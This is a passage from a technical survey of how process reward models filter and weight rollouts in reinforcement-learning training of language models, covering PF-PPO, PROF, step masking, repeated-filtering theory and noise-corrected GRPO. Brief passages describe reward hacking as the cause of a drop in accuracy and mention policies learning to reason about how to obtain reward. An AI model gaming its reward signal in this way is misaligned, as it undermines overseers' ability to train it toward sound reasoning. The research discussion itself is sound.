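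The smaller $k$ is relative to $n$, the more the PRM's ranking shapes the data. A valid solution that uses an unusual method may never be kept. The PRM described earlier that gave 0.40 to a correct base-3 conversion would tend to rank such solutions below more familiar ones.

### Preference pairs with a large score gap

Some training methods learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Ye and colleagues describe methods that keep a pair only if the two scores are far enough apart, since a large gap suggests the scorer is confident. That inference holds only if the scorer is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right.

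Pairing each correct rollout with each incorrect one in the example gives 15 pairs. In three of them, the incorrect response has the higher score. If the rule requires a lead of at least 0.5 for the correct response, four pairs remain:

| Correct | Incorrect | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

These pairs use four of the eight rollouts. The rule excludes the incorrect rollout at 0.70, although comparing it with a correct one could show the policy where a nearly sound solution goes wrong. Requiring a large gap therefore favours obvious contrasts over instructive ones. A problem with no correct rollout produces no pairs, and the policy may need many extra samples to find a correct rollout.

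### Dropping whole prompts

A trainer can also drop a prompt along with all its rollouts. The usual test is the one already built into GRPO: whether the outcomes differ. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $G$ attempts all have the same outcome is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

The chance that all eight rollouts fail is 43% for a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, and 92% for one that it solves 1% of the time. The example prompt has both successful and failed rollouts, so it passes the test and all eight are kept. Another rule has to reduce them to four.

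Dropping prompts shrinks the batch, so in dynamic sampling, which Ye and colleagues call widely accepted, the trainer generates new samples to replace the dropped ones. If the policy solved every problem 10% of the time, filling a batch of 1,024 prompts would require sampling about 1,800. The rule preserves variety within a prompt, but it excludes each of the hardest problems until the policy happens to solve it.

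Step scores can provide a training signal even on prompts where every answer is right. *HaPRL* (2026), a paper on agents that search for visual information, multiplies the outcome reward (0 or 1) by the process score. If half of an all-correct group scores 0.9 and the other half 0.5, the higher-scoring half gets an advantage of +1 and the other half −1. Groups with no correct answers still get an advantage of zero. Because the process score is part of the reward rather than a filter, training directly pushes the policy to raise it, though only on rollouts with correct answers.

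### Dropping unreliable score ranges

A scorer can be more reliable at some scores than others. In *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) had a language model write ten answers to each of 164 programming problems and compared a reward model's scores with the share of answers that were correct. High and low scores were more reliable than middle scores. The pattern also appeared on two other programming benchmarks and two mathematics benchmarks.

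Their method, PF-PPO, changes the sampling stage of PPO, the older update method that GRPO simplifies. The policy writes $N$ responses, the reward model ranks them, and the trainer draws from them with probabilities that depend on rank. Zhang, Shen and colleagues tested three main versions:

- Best-of-N always takes the top response.
- Best-random takes the top response half the time and otherwise picks any of the others at random.
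- Best-worst takes the top response half the time and the bottom one half the time.

PF-PPO's reward model scores whole responses, not steps, and the same score serves as the reward. PF-PPO therefore limits which scores the policy learns from, but still trains the policy to raise them.

To choose a version before training, the researchers measured how well the scores predicted correctness among the responses that each version would keep. They grouped responses with similar scores and calculated the coefficient of determination,

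$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_g (y_g - f_g)^2}{\sum_g (y_g - \bar{y})^2}.$$

Here $y_g$ is the share of correct responses in group $g$, $f_g$ is the share that a straight-line fit predicts from the group's score, and $\bar{y}$ is the average over all groups. A perfect linear fit gives 1. The calculation needs responses whose correctness is known, but no reinforcement learning.

The $R^2$ values below are for the starting policy, and the other columns give the share of problems solved on the first try after training:

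| Rule | $R^2$ | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on all five responses | 0.886 | 80.2% | 75.0% | 29.8% |
| Best-of-N | 0.454 | 75.8% | 71.7% | 16.8% |
| Best-random | 0.922 | 82.9% | 75.9% | 33.0% |
| Best-worst | 0.952 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 30.4% |

$R^2$ is more useful for ruling out a bad rule than for choosing between two good ones. It correctly predicts that best-of-N will do badly, but it ranks best-worst above best-random, even though best-random did better on two of the three benchmarks. The paper gives a second $R^2$ for best-random on the same starting policy, 0.841, which would rank best-random below using no filter. $R^2$ also tends to rise when scores are more spread out, even if the scorer's typical error stays the same, so it favours rules that keep extreme scores.

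The researchers also tried fixed cut-offs in place of ranks. On HumanEval, keeping only responses above a cut-off gave 80.5%, and keeping both high and low scorers gave 81.7%. Ranks did slightly better, which the researchers explain by saying that ranks depend less on how a particular reward model distributes its scores.

PF-PPO generates and scores five responses per prompt but trains on only two on average, which cuts the computation for updates by 60% compared with training on all five. It mostly discards responses with scores in the middle of the range, but the highest and lowest scores can also be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a correct but densely written program got a low score, while a program that put a parenthesis in the wrong place in its output got a high one. Best-worst filtering could push the policy away from the correct program and towards the faulty one.

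### The Process Consistency Filter

Ye and colleagues' Process Consistency Filter (PROF) uses the answer check as the reward and the step scores only to choose among rollouts with the same outcome. It favours rollouts in which the two signals agree, meaning correct answers with high step scores and incorrect answers with low ones.

For $n$ rollouts, of which the trainer will keep $m$, the procedure is as follows:

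1. Check each answer and assign an outcome reward $r_{o,i}$ of +1 or −1.
2. Average the step scores of each rollout.
3. Subtract a penalty $\lambda$ if the rollout has only one step or has at least $H_\lambda$ steps.
4. Multiply the result by the outcome reward to get the consistency score.
5. Separate the correct rollouts from the incorrect ones.
6. Calculate how many to remove from each group so that the numbers kept are as equal as possible.
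7. Rank each group by consistency score and remove the lowest.
8. Calculate GRPO advantages from the outcome rewards of the rollouts that remain.

For rollout $i$, with mean step score $\bar{s}_i$, the consistency score is

$$c_i = r_{o,i}\,(\bar{s}_i - \lambda p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if the rollout has only one step or at least $H_\lambda$ steps, and 0 otherwise.

Multiplying the scores of incorrect rollouts by −1 reverses their order, so 0.15 (now −0.15) ranks above 0.70 (now −0.70). The paper's notation for the final selection is confusing, but its description makes clear that the filter should keep the incorrect rollouts with the lowest step scores.

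Ye and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 and $H_\lambda$ to 30. Since step scores lie between 0 and 1, the penalty outweighs any average, and correct rollouts that incur it are among the first the filter removes. Because the sign changes for incorrect rollouts, the filter first keeps those with one step or at least 30, and training then makes them less likely.

If $n_+$ rollouts are correct and $n_-$ are incorrect, the numbers to remove are

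$$k_+ = \min\left(n-m,\ \left\lceil\frac{(n_+-n_-)+(n-m)}{2}\right\rceil\right), \qquad k_- = n-m-k_+.$$

In the example, $n_+ - n_-$ is 2 and $n-m$ is 4, so the filter removes three correct rollouts and one incorrect one. Ranking each group then leaves the correct rollouts at 0.92 and 0.81 and the incorrect ones at 0.30 and 0.15. (With just one correct rollout in eight, the formula gives $k_+ = -1$, so working code needs a minimum of zero.)

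### Why PROF balances outcomes

The balancing step comes from Xu and colleagues, who select the subset whose rewards vary the most. If rewards are +1 or −1 and a share $q$ of rollouts is correct, the variance is $4q(1-q)$, which is highest when half are correct. They also proved that, for graded rewards, some mixture of the highest and lowest rewards always achieves the maximum variance. They did this by repeatedly swapping a selected reward for an unselected one further from the mean on the same side, which never lowers the variance.

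After balancing, the example has two rewards of +1 and two of −1. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are +1 and −1 instead of +0.77 and −1.29.

The trainer has to recalculate the advantages after filtering. If it kept the four old values, they would add up to −1.03, and the update would lower probabilities more than it raised them. Xu and colleagues got better results on grade-school mathematics by recalculating than by keeping the old values.

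Ranking correct and incorrect rollouts separately also matters. If the filter ranked all eight consistency scores together, the top four in the example would all be correct, and GRPO would again have no learning signal. Ye and colleagues tried a joint ranking after subtracting the average PRM score, which reduces this bias. It still removed too many incorrect rollouts and did worse than the other versions of the filter they compared.

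### PROF-POS and PROF-BOTH

PROF has two main variants. PROF-BOTH ranks rollouts by consistency within both the correct and incorrect groups. PROF-POS ranks only the correct group and removes incorrect rollouts at random. In the example, both variants keep the correct rollouts scored 0.92 and 0.81, but PROF-POS has a two-in-three chance of keeping the incorrect rollout scored 0.70. Training on that rollout would make its sound steps less likely.

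According to Ye and colleagues, the policy usually learns faster with PROF-BOTH, but PROF-POS can be more robust when the PRM is weak or when the policy's responses differ from those the PRM was trained on. Incorrect rollouts often contain several valid steps, which makes their average scores harder to interpret. PROF-POS removes incorrect rollouts at random, so the PRM's mistakes don't affect which of them are kept.

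The table applies each rule to the eight rollouts. To make the rules comparable, it uses GRPO advantages computed from outcome rewards, even for PF-PPO, which normally uses the scorer's output as its reward.

| Rule | Correct rollouts kept | Incorrect rollouts kept | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, or mixed-outcome prompts only | all five | all three | +0.77, −1.29 |
| Threshold of 0.5 on step score | 0.92, 0.81, 0.55 | 0.70 | +0.58, −1.73 |
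| Plain top four | 0.92, 0.81, 0.55 | 0.70 | +0.58, −1.73 |
| Correct, with a threshold of 0.40 | 0.92, 0.81, 0.55, 0.40 | none | 0 |
| Pairs with a gap of at least 0.5 | 0.92, 0.81 | 0.30, 0.15 | learns from pairs |
| Two best and two worst, after PF-PPO | 0.92, 0.81 | 0.30, 0.15 | +1, −1 |
| Balanced at random | any two | any two | +1, −1 |
| PROF-POS | 0.92, 0.81 | any two | +1, −1 |
| PROF-BOTH | 0.92, 0.81 | 0.30, 0.15 | +1, −1 |

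Keeping the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring rollouts gives the same selection as PROF-BOTH here only because the lowest scores belong to incorrect rollouts. If the correct rollout at 0.35 had scored 0.10, this rule would keep it instead of the incorrect one at 0.30. Outcome rewards would then reinforce the correct rollout with the worst reasoning, whereas PROF would have dropped it.

Ye and colleagues also varied how PROF-BOTH combines step scores. Using the mean gave an average accuracy of 51.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, against 50.9% with the minimum and 50.6% with the sum. A correct step wrongly flagged as an error lowers the mean less than the minimum. A version that kept the original ratio of correct to incorrect rollouts also averaged 50.6%, but the paper's benchmark scores for it match those for PROF-POS in all but one place, so one set may be a copying error.

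### What PROF costs

In each iteration of PROF, Ye and colleagues generate and score eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts and train on half of them. Their ordinary GRPO runs generate four responses per prompt and train on all of them. By their rough formula, training on a response takes three times as much compute as a forward pass. If generating a response and scoring it take one unit of compute each, PROF uses 28 units per prompt and GRPO uses 16.

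Oversampling takes less time than one would expect from those units when the hardware can generate many responses in parallel. In a test on eight graphics processors, Xu and colleagues found that generation time per token fell by a factor of 21 when each processor generated 512 responses at once instead of eight. Policy updates ran out of memory beyond 32 responses per processor. With outcome and format rewards and no PRM, training with their selection rule reached 99% of ordinary GRPO's peak accuracy 1.7 to 3 times as fast as GRPO itself did. Gains levelled off at about 64 responses per prompt, and performance for a given training time fell beyond 128.

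Sampling more candidates also creates more chances to keep responses that the PRM has scored wrongly. When Ye and colleagues kept four rollouts and increased the number sampled from four to 16, accuracy rose and then fell, though it fell later for PROF-POS, which gives the PRM less influence. They attribute the drop to reward hacking, and they warn that filtering could remove valid but unusual solutions if the PRM is biased against them.

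Oversampling helps with hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, four attempts include at least one success 34% of the time, and eight do 57% of the time.

PROF is least likely to remove correct rollouts on hard problems. When it keeps four of eight rollouts, it removes correct ones only if there are at least three. That happens in 86% of groups at a success rate of 50%, but in only 4% at a success rate of 10%. A lone correct rollout is kept however low its step scores are, and GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.73. Its reasoning may still be flawed, since ProcessBench annotators found errors in about half of the solutions that reached the correct answer on hard problems. An absolute threshold on step scores would remove a lone flawed success, but the model would then have no correct rollout to learn from on that prompt.

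### Masking individual steps

Dropping a whole trajectory also discards its good steps, which can be a lot of useful work on long tasks. *WebWatcher* (2025) uses a language model to check each step of a web-research agent's trajectory. If the model finds a contradiction or an unjustified tool call, *WebWatcher* removes the entire trajectory, even if the final answer is right.

Masking keeps the full rollout as context but trains only on the steps that pass. If $s_t$ is the score of step $t$, the trainer minimises

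$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \log \pi(a_t \mid \text{task and earlier steps}),$$

where $w_t$ is 1 if $s_t$ exceeds the cut-off and 0 otherwise. The policy still sees the bad steps when it learns what to do next, so it can learn to recover from them without learning to make them.

*WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train a computer-use agent on another model's attempts at web tasks. The researchers collected 16 attempts at each of 1,326 tasks and kept the 13,338 that a judge considered successful. A second model scored each step in these attempts from 0 to 10, and the researchers trained the agent only on steps that scored above 5, which were fewer than half.

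In a comparison on ten websites, the average success rate was 29.9% after training on all 97,000 steps of the successful trajectories and 39.6% after training on only the 46,000 steps that passed. Like the *ClawTrack* experiment, this was one round of imitation, so it does not show how masking affects a policy that generates its own data. Fixed rules can replace the scores, as in *SWE-MeM* (2026), where the trainer masks defective messages in a coding agent's trajectory.

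Masking needs no extra rollouts and can keep hard problems in the data, but it needs a reliable score for every step. It can also keep later steps that depend on a masked mistake. In the coin problem, a trainer could mask the invalid weighings and still train the policy to write "2" after them, because the answer is correct. Labels that mark every step after an uncorrected error as wrong would prevent this.

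In reinforcement learning, masking sets a step's advantage to zero instead of removing the step from the dataset. One method in *ScalePRM* masks incorrect steps in successful solutions and correct steps in failed ones. In the unfiltered example, this would change the advantage of an incorrect step in a successful solution from +0.77 to 0, and that of a correct step in a failed solution from −1.29 to 0. Training would then reinforce only correct steps in successful solutions and discourage only incorrect steps in failed ones.

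*Beyond Imitation* (Yang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies masking to on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates its own responses and learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token. Matching the teacher can penalise a useful step just because the teacher would have written something else. In one response to a geometry problem, a segment that raised the student's estimated chance of success by 0.625 was penalised more than a segment that lowered it by 0.125, because it diverged further from the teacher (0.075 versus 0.049).

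To find such conflicts, the method measures each segment's progress as the change in Monte Carlo step value across it. It merges neighbouring segments if their step values change in the same direction, which cancels the sampling errors at the points between them. It then ranks the merged segments by progress and compares each pair of neighbours in the ranking. If the segment with more progress also diverges more from the teacher, both receive a conflict score equal to the difference in progress times the difference in divergence. The trainer masks the segments with the highest total conflict scores, up to a set percentage of each response. The progress estimates are never used in the reward, but they require extra continuations at every segment boundary.

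## Theory: what repeated filtering with an imperfect scorer does

Filtering once improves the data whenever sound responses pass more often than flawed ones. Whether later rounds improve it further depends on what the policy learns between rounds and whether the scorer keeps making the same mistakes.

### The filtered distribution

Suppose a filter keeps a response $a$ to a prompt $x$ if its score $s(x,a)$ is at least $\tau$, and let $P(x)$ be the probability that a response from the current policy passes. The kept responses then follow the distribution

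$$\pi'(a|x) = \frac{\pi(a|x)\,\mathbf{1}[s(x,a)\ge\tau]}{P(x)},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails. Dividing by $P(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. If four responses have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first and third pass, their new probabilities are 0.67 and 0.33. The first is still twice as likely as the third, and no new response has appeared.

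Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, treat each round of rejection sampling as an attempt to imitate $\pi'$, the current policy's distribution restricted to responses that pass the filter. With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, the next policy would be exactly $\pi'$. All its responses would pass, so a second round with the same scorer and threshold would change nothing. They point out that this conflicts with practice, where one round is rarely enough and the starting model matters.

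A rule that keeps the top-scoring half of the responses removes the other half in every round. If the policy copies the kept data exactly, three rounds leave the top-scoring eighth of the original responses, which a single stricter cut would also have selected. If the original responses were equally likely, each round also lowers entropy by 0.69 nats. Repeated rounds beat one strict cut only if the policy generalises, which means it learns something from the kept responses that improves its new ones.

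Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Huang and colleagues that explains self-improvement as sharpening, in which the model shifts probability towards its higher-quality outputs. They also discuss earlier research on model collapse, in which a generative model gets worse as it trains repeatedly on its own output. Some of that research finds conditions that limit the damage, and one analysis shows how curated data can raise a reward but does not account for finite samples.

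### How soundness changes from round to round

Let $q$ be the share of sound responses before filtering. If the filter keeps a share $t$ of the sound responses and a share $f$ of the flawed ones, the kept data contains sound and flawed responses in the proportion $qt$ to $(1-q)f$. If the next policy reproduces that mix, its share of sound responses, $q'$, satisfies

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{t}{f}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

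If a filter keeps a fraction $t$ of sound responses and a fraction $f$ of flawed ones, each round multiplies the odds that a response is sound by $t/f$. A filter that keeps 80% of sound responses and 40% of flawed ones doubles the odds. So does one that keeps 20% and 10%, but it leaves much less data. If $t/f$ is 1, the filter only shrinks the dataset, and if it is below 1, the filter also lowers the proportion of sound responses.

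In their audit, Ye and colleagues ranked their base model's correct responses by PRM score and dropped the lower half. Of the correct responses, 26.28% were flawed. The filter removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, whereas random removal would have removed 50%.

The flawed responses that survived made up 0.2628 × 0.3412, or about 9.0%, of the original set. Since half of the set remained, about 17.9% of the kept responses were flawed. The filter kept 55.7% of the sound responses and 34.1% of the flawed ones, so $t/f$ is about 1.63, a modest advantage. If the PRM scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a random sound response would outscore a random flawed one about 65% of the time.

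Applying the odds rule three times would raise the share of sound responses from 74% to 82%, 88% and then 92%. This projection is extrapolated from the audit, and Ye and colleagues do not report it. Even if all 2,000 audited samples were correct responses, sampling error alone would put $t/f$ between about 1.4 and 1.9, and the third-round share between 89% and 95%. Errors by the language model that judged the reasoning add more uncertainty.

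The cut was also by rank, so $t$ and $f$ cannot both stay fixed. As the data improves, more sound responses fall in the lower half, which the filter discards. The projection only requires the ratio between $t$ and $f$ to stay the same.

### Why the gains can stop or reverse

A constant ratio is a strong assumption because a PRM's mistakes are systematic: it gives the same text the same score every time. The flawed responses that remain after one round are the ones it scored too highly, so they will tend to pass a second time. The odds rule holds over repeated rounds only if the policy's new flawed responses are as easy to detect as the old ones.

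Suppose instead that one flawed response in ten contains a kind of error that the PRM overrates. The filter keeps 90% of these responses, 28% of the other flawed ones and 56% of the sound ones. The first round matches the audit exactly, since the average over all flawed responses is still 34%. Later rounds are very different:

| Rounds of filtering | Sound, if all flawed responses are equally detectable | Sound, if one in ten is overrated |
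|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 74% |
| 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 88% | 85% |
| 3 | 92% | 84% |
| 4 | 95% | 79% |
| 6 | 98% | 61% |

In the second case, filtering first removes the obvious errors, which hides the growth of the overrated responses. These make up less than 3% of the data at the start, but their odds relative to sound responses rise by a factor of 1.6 per round. A single audit before training cannot distinguish the two cases. Auditing fresh responses after each round could, provided that the auditor does not miss the same errors as the PRM.

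Ye and colleagues also audited correct responses after training, and found flaws in 8% of those from plain GRPO and 6% of those from PROF. The filter therefore raised the odds that a correct response was sound by a factor of about 1.4 over the whole run, which is less than the rule predicts for a single round. The comparison is rough because the percentages are rounded, the responses came from test problems, and PROF removes fewer than half of the correct responses in many groups and none in some. Still, most of the improvement clearly did not come from the PRM.

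The answer check can account for much of the rest, since it is also a filter. If every sound response reaches the right answer and flawed ones do so with probability $\epsilon$, the check multiplies the odds that a response is sound by $1/\epsilon$ without any step scores. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the odds rise fivefold. If the flawed methods keep failing at the same rate, the next round multiplies the odds by five again.

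Flawed methods that reliably reach the right answer escape this pressure. Raising the probability of valid reasoning by ten percentage points raises the share of correct answers by eight points if $\epsilon$ is 0.2, but by only one point if $\epsilon$ is 0.9. A policy that has learned to answer "2" to puzzles like the coin problem therefore gains little accuracy from finding a valid plan. Step scores can add the most in such cases, as long as the PRM detects the flaw.

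The odds rule also holds for features unrelated to soundness. If the PRM passes 60% of responses containing a stock phrase and 40% of those without it, the odds of the phrase rise by half each round. A phrase that starts in 10% of responses would be in 27% after three rounds, even if it never improved a solution.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) studies why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures behind these changes to help find the causes of misaligned traits. The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model of one such trait and finds that more diverse training makes a policy more likely to learn to reason explicitly about how to get reward. Neither work is about PRM filters, but a filter that favours particular styles or strategies is one source of such pressure.

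### The drift towards easy problems

If the policy generates one response per prompt, a prompt's share of the kept data is proportional to its pass rate $P(x)$. If half of the prompts have a pass rate of 90% and the other half 2%, the harder half supplies about 2% of the kept responses.

Taking several samples and keeping one success per problem reduces the imbalance. With $m$ independent attempts, the chance that a problem stays in the data is

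$$P_m(x) = 1 - (1-P(x))^m.$$

At a pass rate of 2%, a problem has a 15% chance of staying in the data after eight attempts. The hard half now supplies 13% of the kept examples, far more than 2% but still far from half. Giving each hard problem a 90% chance of staying would take 114 attempts.

A threshold on step scores strengthens the drift, because a response has to pass the PRM as well as the answer check. Suppose the policy solves a problem 4% of the time and half of those solutions pass the PRM. With eight attempts, the answer check alone would keep the problem 28% of the time, and adding the PRM lowers this to 15%. Some of the excluded solutions will be flawed, but the PRM may underrate others that are valid.

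The drift matters when data is limited, because the policy trains on few examples of how to solve hard problems. It therefore improves on those problems slowly, and solutions to them stay rare in the next round. If the policy could copy the filtered distribution perfectly for every prompt, the drift would not matter, because the distribution for a hard problem does not depend on how many easy problems are in the data. The trainer can limit the effect by drawing prompts from the full set each round. If it carries forward only the prompts that survived, a problem that drops out never returns.

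### What finite data changes

Liu and colleagues' main result for a single round is a lower bound on the next policy's average score, $V$. The policy gets up to $m$ attempts at each prompt, and the trainer keeps the first response that scores at least $\tau$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V \ge \tau\left(1 - \frac{\overline{P_m}}{\min P_m}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of kept responses, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could produce, and the fraction is the average chance that a problem stays in the data divided by the lowest chance for any problem. The guarantee is stronger when more responses are kept and weaker when some problems rarely stay in the data. In the example above, the fraction is 23 with one attempt per prompt, 3.9 with eight and 1.2 with 64.

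The bound applies to graded scores, so $s$ could come from a PRM. It would then guarantee a high average PRM score, but not sound reasoning. The bound requires that every problem has some chance of passing and that one of the possible policies matches the filtered distribution.

The bound is hard to use for prediction because the number of possible policies is so large. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters, $\ln|\Pi|$ is about 89 billion, and the bound would exceed zero only with more than 170 billion kept responses. Liu and colleagues argue that the effective number of policies is much smaller, citing evidence that fine-tuning changes stronger models along relatively few dimensions. Even so, the formula is better for seeing which factors help than for calculating how much data to collect.

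For several rounds, they assume a check that is right or wrong, so that the average score is simply accuracy. They also assume that all but a small share of problems have pass rates above a fixed fraction of the average. Leaving out small correction terms, the guaranteed accuracy after one more round is

$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{k}{\sqrt{x}},$$

where $x$ is the current accuracy and $k$ shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of questions per round. A more accurate policy gets more of its responses accepted. The extra data reduces the error in the next round, and this creates a feedback loop.

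With $k = 0.2$ and a starting accuracy of 50%, the guaranteed accuracy rises to 72%, 76% and 77% over three rounds and then levels off. It rises from round to round only if the starting accuracy is between about 4% and 77%. Below that range, too few responses pass the filter, and above it, the bound on the next policy's accuracy is lower than the current policy's accuracy. Four times as many questions would halve $k$ and widen the range to between 1% and 89%.

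These are limits on what the theory can guarantee, and a real policy may do better. Liu and colleagues did find that gains on mathematics problems shrank over successive rounds and sometimes became losses when the problems were very easy or very hard for the model. But the multi-round result assumes a perfect filter, so the predicted levelling-off comes from limited data alone. An imperfect scorer would be a separate cause, and the accuracy curve alone would not show which was responsible.

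The theory also suggests countering the drift towards easy problems by training on them first and raising the difficulty each round. Liu and colleagues derive a better guarantee for this schedule than for a constant mixture, provided that there are enough questions and the difficulty rises in moderate steps. The order hardly matters if adjacent levels are too similar, and if they are too far apart, a policy trained on one level succeeds too rarely at the next. In tests on finding shortest paths in graphs, the schedule began to outperform the mixture at roughly 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round. It usually helped most when accuracy on the easiest level was about 15% to 40% higher, in relative terms, than on the next.

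### Noisy rewards in GRPO

The odds rule describes a policy that imitates whatever passes. GRPO also learns from failures, and a noisy scorer affects it differently. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, study a reward of 1 or 0 that is sometimes wrong. Correct responses receive a 1 with probability $t$, and incorrect ones with probability $f$. If the true success rate is $p$, the average observed reward is

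$$f + (t-f)p.$$

A rise of ten percentage points in true accuracy therefore raises the observed reward by $10(t-f)$ points. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation, the scorer's errors multiply the average update by $t-f$. In GRPO, they multiply it by $t-f$ times the ratio of the true reward's standard deviation to the observed reward's. When $t$ equals $f$, the reward carries no information about correctness, and when $t$ is lower than $f$, training pushes the policy toward incorrect answers.

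Filtering thus depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, and this kind of policy update on their difference. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the rates for three reward models that score whole responses:

| Scorer | $t$ | $f$ | $t/f$ | $t-f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B reward model, mathematics | 0.68 | 0.22 | 3.1 | 0.46 |
| AceMath 7B, mathematics | 0.61 | 0.02 | 30 | 0.59 |
| RM-Mistral 7B, programming | 0.77 | 0.53 | 1.4 | 0.24 |
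| PRM in Ye and colleagues' audit | 0.56 | 0.34 | 1.6 | 0.22 |

The last row comes from the audit calculation and is about telling sound reasoning from flawed reasoning among correct answers, which is harder than telling right answers from wrong ones. AceMath almost never accepts an incorrect response, so it would be an excellent filter for rejection sampling, although it would discard 39% of correct responses.

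For GRPO with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for departing from the starting policy, El Mansouri and colleagues extend an earlier formula for the success rate in each round. Without a small stabilising constant, and rewritten as odds, it is

$$\frac{p_{k+1}}{1-p_{k+1}} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\exp\left(\frac{t-f}{\beta\,\tilde\sigma_k}\right),$$

where $p_0$ is the starting policy's success rate and $\tilde\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards in round $k$. The multiplier applies to the starting odds every time, because the penalty keeps pulling the policy back. The success rate therefore approaches a fixed point instead of rising without limit.

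A proof shows that noise always lowers this fixed point, but that the policy stays better than the starting one as long as $t > f$. The size of the drop depends on $\beta$. Starting from 50% with $\beta = 2$, the fixed point is about 76% with a perfect reward and 61% with the error rates of the Llama reward model. With $\beta = 0.04$, a more typical setting, both are above 99.9%.

Measured losses are much larger than that. El Mansouri and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school mathematics and randomly flipped some of the rewards. Accuracy was 74.3% with clean rewards, 65.9% when $t-f$ was 0.5, and 48.4% when it was 0.1. The formula assumes that every update finds the best possible policy for each prompt, whereas real training takes small steps based on a few samples. Most of the loss is more plausibly due to the shrinking update than to the lower fixed point.

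Their correction replaces the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f}{t-f}.$$

With the Llama reward model's error rates, the correction changes the reward for a pass to +1.70 and the reward for a fail to −0.47. Correct responses then receive an average reward of 1 and incorrect ones an average of 0, as they would with a perfect scorer. In the flipped-reward tests, the correction raised accuracy from 65.9% to 70.6% and from 48.4% to 56.3%.

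In Dr. GRPO, subtracting the group average cancels the shift, so the correction amounts to dividing every advantage by $t-f$. This restores the average size of the update relative to the penalty, but misjudged responses stay misjudged. In standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation would also cancel this rescaling, so El Mansouri and colleagues also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of its noise-free value.

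The evidence for that second change is weaker. Correcting the rewards without changing the standard deviation should make no difference in GRPO, but with the Llama reward model it lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.8%. The full correction raised accuracy to 79.1%. This 2.6-point gain is smaller than the 3.7-point drop, so much of it could be variation between runs.

The noise model also assumes that the scorer is equally likely to pass any incorrect response. Under this assumption, a policy cannot learn which errors earn rewards, so the proof that it stays above its starting point does not cover reward hacking. The difference between the pass rates did not predict which reward model would train better. AceMath has the larger difference, but a small Llama model trained without correction reached only 52.5% with AceMath, compared with 64.0% with the Llama reward model. One possible reason is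 that the researchers estimated the error rates partly on correct solutions whose numbers they had altered, which may look quite different from a policy's own mistakes.

Weak scorers also take the most data to measure. By El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, estimating $t-f$ to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect responses when the true difference is 0.46, and more than 4,500 of each when it is 0.22, the figure for the PRM in the audit.

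### The step rewards already inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that GRPO with outcome rewards distinguishes between steps when rollouts begin with the same text. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If three rollouts share an opening and then diverge, training adds up their three advantages when it adjusts the probability of the opening's tokens. The result is the same as if a PRM had scored the opening by the average outcome of the three rollouts. This average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the step's value, computed from rollouts that the trainer has already generated.

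The proof covers a version of GRPO in which every token in the group has equal weight and training updates the policy once per batch. It also requires some rollouts in a group to start with the same tokens; otherwise, the implicit step scores are just the outcome rewards. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with six rollouts per prompt, 99.8% of 6,700 groups had some overlap. A group counts as overlapping even if only two rollouts share a first token, so the share of text in common is more informative. That share rose sharply during training as accuracy levelled off.

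Because these implicit scores come only from final answers, they cannot identify a flawed step that leads to a correct answer. But a PRM filter can change the scores by removing rollouts. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, with five correct and three incorrect, suppose that two flawed-correct rollouts and one incorrect one open with the same invalid weighing. Their average outcome is +0.33, slightly above the group's average of 0.25, so unfiltered GRPO makes the invalid opening a little more likely. If PROF drops the two flawed-correct rollouts and keeps the incorrect one in a balanced set of four, the opening's advantage becomes −1, so training now makes it less likely, even though no step score was added to the reward.

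Sullivan and Koller also identify a drawback of the implicit scores. A shared opening counts once for every rollout that contains it, which magnifies its effect. In their example, six rollouts have rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the third, fourth and fifth share an opening. The opening's average reward is 0.33 and the group's is 0.42, so the opening gets an advantage of −0.22, counted three times. Training makes the best rollout's opening less likely because two other rollouts went wrong after it.

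The modified method, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share it up to that point. On five mathematics benchmarks, this raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 48.4% to 55.8% without a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and from 53.9% to 57.4% with one. A small Llama model improved from 8.4% to 10.0% without the penalty but fell from 10.0% to 9.7% with it. Filtering does not correct for shared openings in this way, and a PRM that favours one familiar opening will leave more copies of it in the group.

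## Controlled experiments: step scores as a filter, as a reward, or not used

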